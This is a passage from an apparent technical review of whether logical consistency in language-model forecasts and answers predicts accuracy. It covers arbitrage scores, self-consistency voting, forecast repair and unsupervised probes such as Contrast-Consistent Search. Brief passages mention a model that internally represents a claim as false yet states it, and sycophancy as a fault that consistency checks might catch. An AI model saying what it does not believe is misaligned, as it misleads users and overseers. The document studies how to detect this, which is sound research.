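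Paleka and colleagues mention that Raj and colleagues found little to no correlation in 2023 between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about falsehoods that people often repeat. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the likely reason for the result still applies. A model that has learned a popular misconception will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

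Paleka and colleagues excluded every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, including the smallest Llama model without reasoning. They did this to avoid inflating the correlation, which a forecaster that is bad at everything would strengthen. But the rule would also exclude a coherent dogmatist, whose confident wrong forecasts would score far worse than 0.25. The correlations therefore apply only to forecasters that are already better than a constant 50%, and a developer without an answer key can't apply that filter.

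### Large differences in coherence, small differences in accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 pairs of a stock and a date. For each pair, every model gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. Average arbitrage scores varied almost a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

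The two rankings nevertheless agree closely. Their Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw scores, is 0.91. With 15 models, this means a typical model's positions in the two rankings differ by about two places. It therefore seems reasonable to use the arbitrage score to exclude the most incoherent models, at least for forecasts of this kind.

Choosing among models that are already fairly coherent is harder. GPT-OSS-120B's average score of 0.002 means that its answers for a stock can, on average, be made coherent by moving each one by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A rival with a score of 0.004 would be twice as incoherent, but fixing its answers would take shifts of at most about 0.4 points, which would hardly change its Brier score. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst Brier scores is 0.019, which is how much a forecaster's score worsens if it is 14 points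 away from the right probability on every question. If two nearly coherent models differ much in accuracy, they must be close to different coherent forecasts, and the arbitrage score can't show which of those is better. A small lead in coherence could still be a weak sign of greater general skill.

Individual pairs of models show the same problem. Of the 105 pairs, 101 differ clearly in arbitrage score and 32 differ clearly in Brier score, so at least 69 differ clearly in coherence but not in accuracy. Some of those would probably also differ clearly in Brier score with more than 100 stock-days, because luck in the outcomes affects Brier scores but not arbitrage scores. When outcomes are scarce, an arbitrage score may even rank models better than a noisy Brier score does, but a clear lead in coherence doesn't establish a clear lead in accuracy.

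### General capability as a common cause

The simplest explanation for these correlations is that better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the result. For comparison, they looked up each model's error rate on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. That error rate correlates with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The exam involves no forecasting, yet it predicts forecasting accuracy nearly as well as the combined arbitrage score, which correlates with the Brier score at 0.62 and 0.49.

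If the ability that MMLU measures were the only link between consistency and accuracy, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with MMLU, which is at most 0.55 in one case and 0.38 in the other. The actual correlations are higher, so consistency may carry some information that MMLU does not. But the differences are only 0.07 and 0.11 among about a dozen forecasters, and MMLU is an imperfect measure of capability.

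Memory is another possible common cause of consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar used stock returns from late 2025, and several of the models have training data that extends past that period. A model that remembered the outcomes could give every event a probability of 0 or 1 and be perfectly coherent and accurate without any skill at forecasting. Andrews and Sarkar withheld the companies' names, which makes this less likely, and GPT-OSS-120B came out before the period began.

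Fluri and colleagues could not check their models' forecasts for accuracy, but their experiments suggest that capability raises consistency. From GPT-3.5-turbo to its successor GPT-4, the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 52.6% to 10.9% on negation, from 30.8% to 12.5% on paraphrases, and from 42.0% to 16.0% on forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction over time, such as a world record. On Bayes' rule, the hardest check, it fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. Randomness in the models' replies explains little of the inconsistency, since asking the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it. In chess, giving Leela Chess Zero eight times as much search cut its consistency failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

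They also instructed the models to write down the opposite of each question first and then answer both. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell to 2.9% on negation but rose to 17.3% on paraphrases, and it did not change significantly on Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo also got better on negation and worse on paraphrases. The more capable model did better on every check, but an instruction that targeted negation did not reliably improve results on the other checks. This is what one would expect if models that do well on one check tend to do well on others mainly because they are more capable.

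A model can also be consistent for reasons other than capability. GPT-3.5-turbo, a very inconsistent forecaster, rarely contradicted itself in the bail decisions described earlier. Fluri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of facts in each record, which lets a model follow a simple rule that may be legally wrong. A score also depends on how hard someone looks for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find chess positions that made Leela contradict itself, and found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% of random ones. In a model that predicts human-rights rulings, rewording a random fact rarely changed the decision, but rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of its findings of no violation. Differences between tasks and test questions add noise to any comparison, especially when the scores come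 from different tests.

### Agreement among samples, question by question

For someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know which of its answers to trust, the relevant score is usually agreement among repeated samples. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The answers were collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who asked each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

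In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, agreement predicted whether the most common answer was right, with Spearman correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally a better predictor on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA. Written-out reasoning made the mid-sized model, GPT-4.1 mini, more accurate, but only marginally improved agreement as a predictor.

Agreement was least informative for the largest model. On the same GPQA questions, the full GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 89% of the time and its majority answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 82% and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. The full model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and found the same difference in agreement, but both models were right 48% of the time.

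Both agreement and accuracy rose from GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, to mini. A rise that then flattens is the sign of extremal failure, but with only three models it may mean little. The pattern can also be read as causal failure. Ding suggests, without claiming to have identified the cause, that training on human preferences may concentrate a model's answers without making them right more often. In that case, the developer intervened on agreement, even if unintentionally.

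Smaller models can do worse still. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two models with seven to eight billion parameters. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, where guessing would give 25%. Llama was right more often on the questions where its answers agreed least.

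In the same experiment, majority voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But compared with drawing one sample, it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. The average gain is therefore a poor guide to how voting affects a typical hard question.

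Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why wrong answers agree so often. Using some of the runs in Ding's data, they estimated which wrong answers the model tended to give on each question, then simulated independent draws with those tendencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in the wrong runs on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. With five open-weight models, it reproduced practically all of it. Most wrong agreement therefore occurs because the model consistently tends to give the same wrong answer to a question, in which case more samples don't help.

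They also computed how well agreement separates right majority answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one with a probability between 0.61 and 0.85, depending on the model and test, compared with 0.5 by chance. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives when it always picks the most likely word and gives again in all 15 random samples. An agreement score can't detect these errors any better than chance, because they have full agreement, like the model's surest correct answers. According to Zhang, Tang and colleagues, that paper found no decline in these errors as models get larger.

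### Different models, same wrong answer

Counting how many models agree on an answer works well as a guard against one model's habitual mistakes only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

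Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some shared "errors" may be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, and two accurate models would tend to agree on those. Ding found a similar overlap between GPT and Claude models in a smaller, exploratory comparison.

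Suppose two models are both right on 75% of questions and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on a wrong answer 5% of the time, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, they agree on a wrong answer 9% of the time, and only 89% of the answers they agree on are right. Agreement is still good evidence in the second case, but the share of agreed answers that are wrong has risen from 6% to 11%.

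The 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 30% of questions, both are wrong on 20%, and they give the same wrong answer on 12%. Kim and colleagues' measure is then 12/20, or 60%, and this one is 12/40, or 30%. Someone deciding whether a second model adds a useful check needs to consider both measures.

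### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

A correlation across models compares each model's average consistency with its average accuracy, which helps in choosing a model. A correlation across questions holds the model fixed and helps in choosing which of its answers to trust. A correlation across training steps follows one model as it changes and helps a developer see whether more consistency comes with more accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation across models, as did Andrews and Sarkar, while Ding and Bahuguna mainly measured the one across questions.

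General capability can make consistency and accuracy correlate across models even if consistency doesn't predict which of a model's answers are right and training for it doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose three models of increasing capability have consistency scores of 60%, 75% and 90% and accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation across models is perfect. But each model might be just as consistent on the questions it gets wrong as on those it gets right, in which case consistency would not help in choosing among its answers. Training the weakest model until its consistency reached 90% might also leave its accuracy at 40%.

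The correlation across questions can also exist without the correlations across models or training steps. In Ding's data, agreement predicts correctness within both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but the more self-consistent model is not the more accurate one. The model in the earlier example shows the same for training steps. It was right 70% of the time on four questions with two possible answers and 40% of the time on six others. Its agreement is 70% on the first four, where its usual answer is right, and 60% on the rest, where its usual answer is wrong. Before training, agreement therefore perfectly separates right majority answers from wrong ones, yet training on the majority vote lowers the model's accuracy from 52% to 40%.

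Even for a single model, the result can depend on which samples one compares. In a later, unreviewed revision of the same paper, Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen preferred the answer letter it chose over the other letters. Across all questions together, a strong preference was 5.9 percentage points more common among correct samples than among incorrect ones. Among samples for the same question, Bahuguna detected no difference. The signal could help identify which questions are easy for the model, but not which of two conflicting answers to believe.

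Comparisons across models are good evidence of regressional Goodhart, because consistency is positively but loosely related to accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about extreme scores. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models when Paleka and colleagues tested it, still failed the negation check on 58% of the website pairs. A pair failed if its violation exceeded a threshold equivalent to giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Some of Andrews and Sarkar's models come much closer to full coherence, but 15 models are too few to rule out a rare type that is coherent and badly wrong.

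Comparisons across models provide no evidence for or against causal failure. If the correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.6, a model two standard deviations above average in consistency is expected to be 1.2 standard deviations above average in accuracy. This is true whether the two are correlated only because knowledge improves both, or also because consistency itself improves accuracy, perhaps because a model that compares its answers to related questions catches some of its mistakes. But if a developer raises an average model's consistency by two standard deviations without teaching it anything else, the expected gain in accuracy is zero if knowledge explains the whole correlation, and 1.2 standard deviations if the effect of consistency on accuracy explains all of it. Testing more models would give a more precise estimate of the correlation, but it would not distinguish between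 these two explanations.

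## Experiments that impose consistency on a forecaster's answers

To tell these two explanations apart, researchers have to change a forecaster's consistency and check whether its accuracy changes too. Several teams have done this, either by adjusting a model's forecasts until they are consistent or by altering the prompt. Their experiments test for causal Goodhart more directly than any comparison across models. They provide little evidence about extremal failure, because they usually start with a reasonable forecaster and change its answers only slightly, and none about adversarial failure, because nobody in them gains from a misleading score.

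### Moving to the nearest coherent forecast

Replacing a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, measured by the sum of the squared changes, never raises the total squared error, whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5). If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the event doesn't happen, the two original errors swap places and the totals are the same.

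To prove this for any set of events, write p for the list of stated probabilities, q for the nearest coherent list and v for the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Then

|p − v|² = |p − q|² + |q − v|² + 2(p − q)·(q − v).

The left side is the total squared error before the repair, and |q − v|² is the total afterwards. The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving q slightly toward v would bring it closer to p. The moved q would still be coherent, because v is coherent and any mixture of two coherent forecasts is coherent, so the original q would not have been the nearest coherent list to p. The repair therefore lowers the total by at least |p − q|², the squared distance it moves the forecasts. In the example, that is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For a pair that adds up to 1.1 instead of 1.2, it is 0.005.

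The guarantee applies to the total error, so a single forecast can still get worse. If the event in the example happens, the error on the event rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error on the negation falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who asked about the negation only to run the check then has a worse forecast of the event, which is the only forecast they needed.

The guarantee doesn't extend to other coherent forecasts either. The forecaster could keep 0.6 for the event and lower the negation to 0.4, which is just as coherent as (0.5, 0.5). The total error falls from 0.52 to 0.32 if the event happens, but rises to 0.72 if it doesn't. Among all coherent pairs, only those that give the event a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51 do at least as well as the original pair in both cases. The proof fails for every coherent point except the nearest because the last term of the equation is negative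 for at least one outcome.

Which consistent forecasts are nearest also depends on the scoring rule. Paleka and colleagues use the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Their bettor's profit is the improvement in the total logarithmic score, so their repair guarantees an improvement at least as large as the arbitrage score. The logarithmic repair also turns (0.6, 0.6) into (0.5, 0.5), but it turns (0.89, 0.01) into about (0.966, 0.034), where the squared-error repair gives (0.94, 0.06). If the event doesn't happen, the logarithmic repair raises the total squared error from 1.77 to 1.87, so a developer who repairs forecasts by one score and grades them by another has no guarantee of improvement.

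*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to show how a repair can make a single forecast worse. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which can't both be right. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse, because the repair can't identify which forecast is wrong. The pair as a whole still gets closer to the truth, since true probabilities are coherent and the proof applies to them as well as to outcomes.

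### Arbitraging a forecaster against itself

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a language model's forecasts to make them more consistent. For each question, it generates related questions that fit a consistency check and asks the model for a probability on each. It then computes the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model, and returns the one for the original question.

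Even a program like this doesn't automatically pass the check it uses. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program answers about 0.55 to the original question and about 0.65 to the first paraphrase, because it adjusts each answer to fit a different paraphrase. Applying the program to its own output narrows the gap but quickly becomes expensive. With all ten checks, each question takes 49 calls to a model, and four rounds take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues put the cost at roughly $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only three of the checks.

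The table gives their results on the news questions after four rounds. Violations are average arbitrage scores, and lower is better in every column.

| Repaired on | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
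| negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it used. (The table has no column for expected evidence, where violations fell from 0.015 to 0.007.) Repairing on negation improved the negation score by almost 90%, and a developer who watched only that score would have seen only the improvement. But the repair also doubled violations of the conditional check, one of the best guides to accuracy across models, and made the forecasts less accurate. Most of this damage came in the first round, which raised the Brier score to 0.204.

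Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks, and they base their warning about Goodharting a consistency metric on this result. The conclusion is clearly right for imposing the negation check. It seems a little too negative for imposing the expected-evidence check, which lowered the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by about 6%. But the share of negation pairs above their threshold still rose from 43% to 53%, even as the average violation fell. These results all come from one small model, and the tables include no margins of error.

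The gains may also have little to do with consistency. Repairing on paraphrases averages several answers to the same question, which cancels noise. The expected-evidence check asks how likely the event is if some other event happens and if it doesn't, which could bring in considerations the model had missed. Paleka and colleagues expected this check to help for that reason, and suggest comparing it with a model that thinks about the related questions before answering. Without that comparison, one can't separate the benefit of the extra thought from the benefit of the repair. Passing these three checks doesn't make a forecaster accurate, since one who answers 50% to everything passes them all.

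### Equally coherent, unequally accurate

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast the answers to questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions from prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a group of related ones: its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a chain of ever broader events. Groups averaged about seven questions. The test used 1,587 original questions published between May and July 2026.

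They then compared ways of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts. Their own method trains a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reconcile the forecasts in each group after reading them, their questions and the reasoning behind them. The training objective has three terms with nearly equal weights: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, the size of the consistency violations, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Because the training uses outcomes, an improvement in accuracy isn't evidence that consistency caused it.

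The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The first column of results covers probabilities that must sum to 1, and the second covers chains of broader events. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Sums | Chains | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent forecast | −100% | −100% | −2.79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the group coherent | −100% | −100% | +3.98% |
| GPT-5.1 given the group and the reasoning | −18% | −2% | −5.83% |
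| Average of ten forecasts per question | −42% | −53% | −6.57% |
| Trained reconciler | −86% | −83% | −9.32% |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | −82% | −79% | −2.67% |
| Reconciler without the consistency term | −52% | −37% | −9.69% |
| Reconciler given ten forecasts of one question | −58% | −50% | −8.88% |

The top two methods removed every measured violation, so they would get the same consistency score, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. GPT-5.1 was told to reassess the forecasts and choose the coherent probabilities that best matched its judgment, so it could choose probabilities far from the nearest coherent point. It also wasn't given the reasoning behind the original forecasts. When it was given that reasoning and no list of constraints, it improved accuracy but barely improved consistency.

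Even the 2.79% gain from the nearest coherent forecast doesn't follow from the guarantee, because the Brier score here counts only the original questions. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although each negation is the same question turned around. The squared violation within each pair averaged 0.047. From these figures, one can calculate that repairing each pair on its own would lower the average error per forecast from (0.152 + 0.176)/2 = 0.164 to 0.164 − 0.047/4 = 0.152, as the guarantee requires. But the original questions would still score 0.152, so all of the improvement would be on the negations.

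This probably explains why repairing on negation hurt ArbitrageForecaster, which returns only the forecast for the original question. If GPT-4o-mini is even worse than GPT-5.1 at answering negated questions, mixing in those answers adds more error than it removes. The full repair in the table did better than the negation repair alone would have, presumably because it also used the alternatives and the chains.

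The trained reconciler's accuracy came mainly from its reasoning. Without it, the model removed almost as many violations but kept less than a third of its gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues argue that reasoning lets the model judge which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence, which repairing the numbers alone can't do.

The closest thing to a controlled test of consistency is a comparison with a version trained without the consistency term. Both versions use the same model, questions and reasoning, and only the training objective differs. Adding the term raised the reduction in violations from 52% to 86% for sums and from 37% to 83% for chains. The Brier score hardly changed, and the small difference favored the version without the term (p = 0.70). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.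 Removing the term also doubled the weight on known outcomes, from 0.33 to 0.66, which could have hidden a small benefit of consistency. A large effect on accuracy should still have shown up.

The related questions didn't clearly improve accuracy either. A reconciler that read ten separate forecasts of the same question was almost as accurate as one that read the whole group (p = 0.78). Simply averaging ten forecasts gave much less consistent answers than the full method, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Yuan and colleagues say their method needs the related questions, the consistency term and the reasoning to improve accuracy and consistency together. That is a fair reading of the table, but only the reasoning made a detectable difference to accuracy alone.

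### Training for accuracy and measuring consistency

The reverse experiment is to train a forecaster for accuracy without rewarding consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions that language models had written from news articles, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On the news questions, they rewarded the model for the right answer and for stating a suitable level of confidence. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, made more accurate forecasts on later news and matched some much larger models.

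It also became somewhat more consistent. On Paleka and colleagues' checks for questions that resolve by 2028, its average arbitrage score fell from 0.031 to 0.026, or by 15%. The improvement was 75% on the check for two events both happening and 67% on the check for one event implying another. On negation, however, violations rose by 46%. With violations measured in standard deviations, the overall improvement was only 4%, and negation got worse by 37%. (Chandak and colleagues give improvements of 44% and 19% in their main text, but the check-by-check results in their appendix average to 15% and 4%.)

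This loosely fits the idea that better forecasting ability produces consistency as a by-product. Anyone who judged the training by the negation check alone would have concluded that it was failing. One possible reason for the decline is that nearly all the training questions asked for a short written answer, such as a name or a place, while the consistency checks ask for the probability of a yes-or-no event.

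Yuan and colleagues' reconciler also became more consistent when trained without the consistency term. Its training rewarded accuracy and closeness to the original forecasts, yet it cut the squared error on negation by 52% and on sets of alternatives by 67%. Unlike OpenForecaster, it had access to the related questions while answering, which may be why its consistency improved so much more. Training for accuracy improved consistency in both cases, but adding the consistency term to the reconciler's training did not detectably improve its accuracy.

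### Changing consistency with a prompt

Andrews and Sarkar changed a model's consistency without training it. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the 14 events for each stock separately, its average arbitrage score was 0.002. When they put all 14 into one prompt, the score fell almost to zero, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also improved consistency, but pairing events that had weaker logical connections reduced it.

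The near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that sees all 14 events together can make its answers perfectly coherent by addition. The events are all the combinations of four ranges of returns, except the impossible one and the certain one. The model can give the four ranges any probabilities that sum to 1, then add these to get the other ten.

Other changes to the prompt made the model less consistent. The arbitrage score rose when the requester mentioned that their phone battery was at 70% or that they had had coffee that morning. It rose most when the requester expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some irrelevant details raised incoherence by an order of magnitude. Averaging five answers helped only a little because 95% of the answers were identical all five times, so the inconsistency was mostly a stable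 response to the wording.

Useful information could lower consistency, just as a useless remark could. Naming the company made the forecasts less coherent, and adding a current headline about it made them much less coherent. A headline might well improve a forecast of the next day's return, so accuracy could have risen while consistency fell. Giving the model a count of past returns in each range made it more consistent, but telling it to count them itself and adjust from there made it considerably less consistent.

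Andrews and Sarkar don't report accuracy for any of these variations, although they had the outcomes and used them to grade the standard prompts. Their results show how easily a prompt can change consistency scores, but not how those changes affect accuracy. The closest evidence comes from instructing GPT-5.1 to make a whole group of forecasts coherent, which produced perfect consistency scores but less accurate forecasts. Fluri and colleagues' instruction to consider the opposite question, described earlier, improved the targeted consistency check but didn't reliably improve the others.

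### The case for optimizing consistency

Some researchers want developers to train for consistency anyway. Pres and colleagues argue for this in a position paper, partly because no single answer reveals faults such as sycophancy. Andrews proposes a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes violations of the axioms of rational choice and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Andrews and Sarkar add that the arbitrage score gives an exact reward for a whole set of answers, which may be less noisy than a trained reward model's judgment. They also take the result with all 14 events in one prompt as a sign that models can be more coherent than they usually are, and suggest training models to think through related questions before answering one.

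Another argument for consistency is that people use forecasts to make decisions, and Yuan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to act on two forecasts that contradict each other. By this argument, consistency is worth having even if it doesn't improve accuracy, as long as it doesn't reduce accuracy much. Their experiment supports this. The consistency term removed most of the remaining violations, with no detectable loss of accuracy, in a model that was also trained to learn from outcomes and stay near the original forecasts. This is the kind of use Andrews has in mind, and it follows Pres and colleagues' own advice against training on consistency alone.

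The evidence that consistency makes forecasts more accurate is much weaker. The best evidence is the modest gain from moving to the nearest coherent forecast. The comparison with and without a consistency term showed no gain, and optimizing for negation made GPT-4o-mini worse.

Andrews and Sarkar's suggestion about related questions remains largely untested. All the repairs described here revise forecasts that a model has already made, so they can't change which evidence it looks for. A model that learned to work out what else would have to be true if its forecast were right might search for different facts and find its own mistakes. The reconciler's results offer only limited support for this idea, since reading ten attempts at one question helped it about as much as reading a group of related ones. But the reconciler worked from research it hadn't done itself, and a forecaster trained from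 the start to check its answers against each other might do better.

Consistency is most appealing where nobody has correct answers, but that is where the evidence is least reassuring. The trained reconciler needed outcomes. Of the methods here that used no outcomes and aimed directly at consistency, the best improved the Brier score by about 6% and the worst worsened it by about 9%. A developer without outcomes could not have told them apart by their scores on the targeted checks. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the most accurate method that learned nothing from outcomes was averaging ten forecasts of the same question, which removed about half of the violations even though it wasn't designed to enforce any logical relation.

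## Searches for coherent labels and coherent internal features

The forecasting experiments made small changes to reasonable starting answers. A computer can also start with no answers and search for whatever is most coherent. Researchers have run such searches over sets of true-or-false labels and over a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Both kinds of search optimize for consistency much harder than adjusting existing answers does.

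### Contrast-Consistent Search

A language model may represent internally that a statement is false and still write it, for example because it is imitating a common misconception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to find that representation without labels. CCS assumes that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features inside a model are likely to satisfy.

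CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text, so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its probability for the "No" text, training minimizes the average over all questions of

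[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The left-hand term is the negation check. A probe could pass it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term penalizes this. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a loss of 0.01. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from one for falsehood. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires the correct labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the right reading without labels. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so conjunctions should be false more often than their parts.

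Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model did not get worse. That suggested CCS was detecting something closer to what the model knew than to what it would say next.

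### Any feature fits the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. For any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − h]² = 0. The other term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0, so every such rule gives the lowest possible loss. Most labelings were incoherent in the race with five runners, but with ten unrelated questions and only the negation check, all 1,024 labelings are coherent.

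They also proved that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be turned into any other classifier without increasing the loss. The conversion replaces each of the probe's two probabilities p with 1 − p wherever the probe gives an unwanted answer.

These theorems show that bad probes with a perfect loss exist, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe is linear, and most arbitrary ways of sorting questions don't correspond to any direction in a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they planted rival features and tested what the probes learned.

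One experiment tested whether probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, the same as guessing. Of 50 CCS probes trained from different random starting points, a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

Another version of the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to have Alice repeat her opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may not represent anyone's beliefs. They may only detect whether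 the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

That explanation doesn't work for a subtler experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics.

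Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction along which the paired activations differ most and does not use logical consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons's calculation that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. So the consistency loss probably contributed little to CCS's successes. When so many features have a nearly perfect loss, something other than coherence must determine which one CCS finds, and here it seems to be how prominent a feature is in the activations.

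Collin Burns argued in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so someone could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs could pass consistency checks far stricter than negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by clustering the activations and normalizing each cluster separately. This may help with a distractor like "Banana", which splits the activations into obvious groups, but it doesn't address the theorem, since every remaining feature still fits the loss equally well.

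### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search over labels instead of activations, and use a more demanding definition of coherence. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabeled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It scores a set of true-or-false labels as

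α × Σᵢ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions.

P is the probability that a pretrained language model, one trained only to predict text, gives a label after reading the rest of the labeled examples. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. It is high when the labels seem to fit a single concept the model recognizes. Contradictions are violations of simple rules, such as the rule that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The constant α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions.

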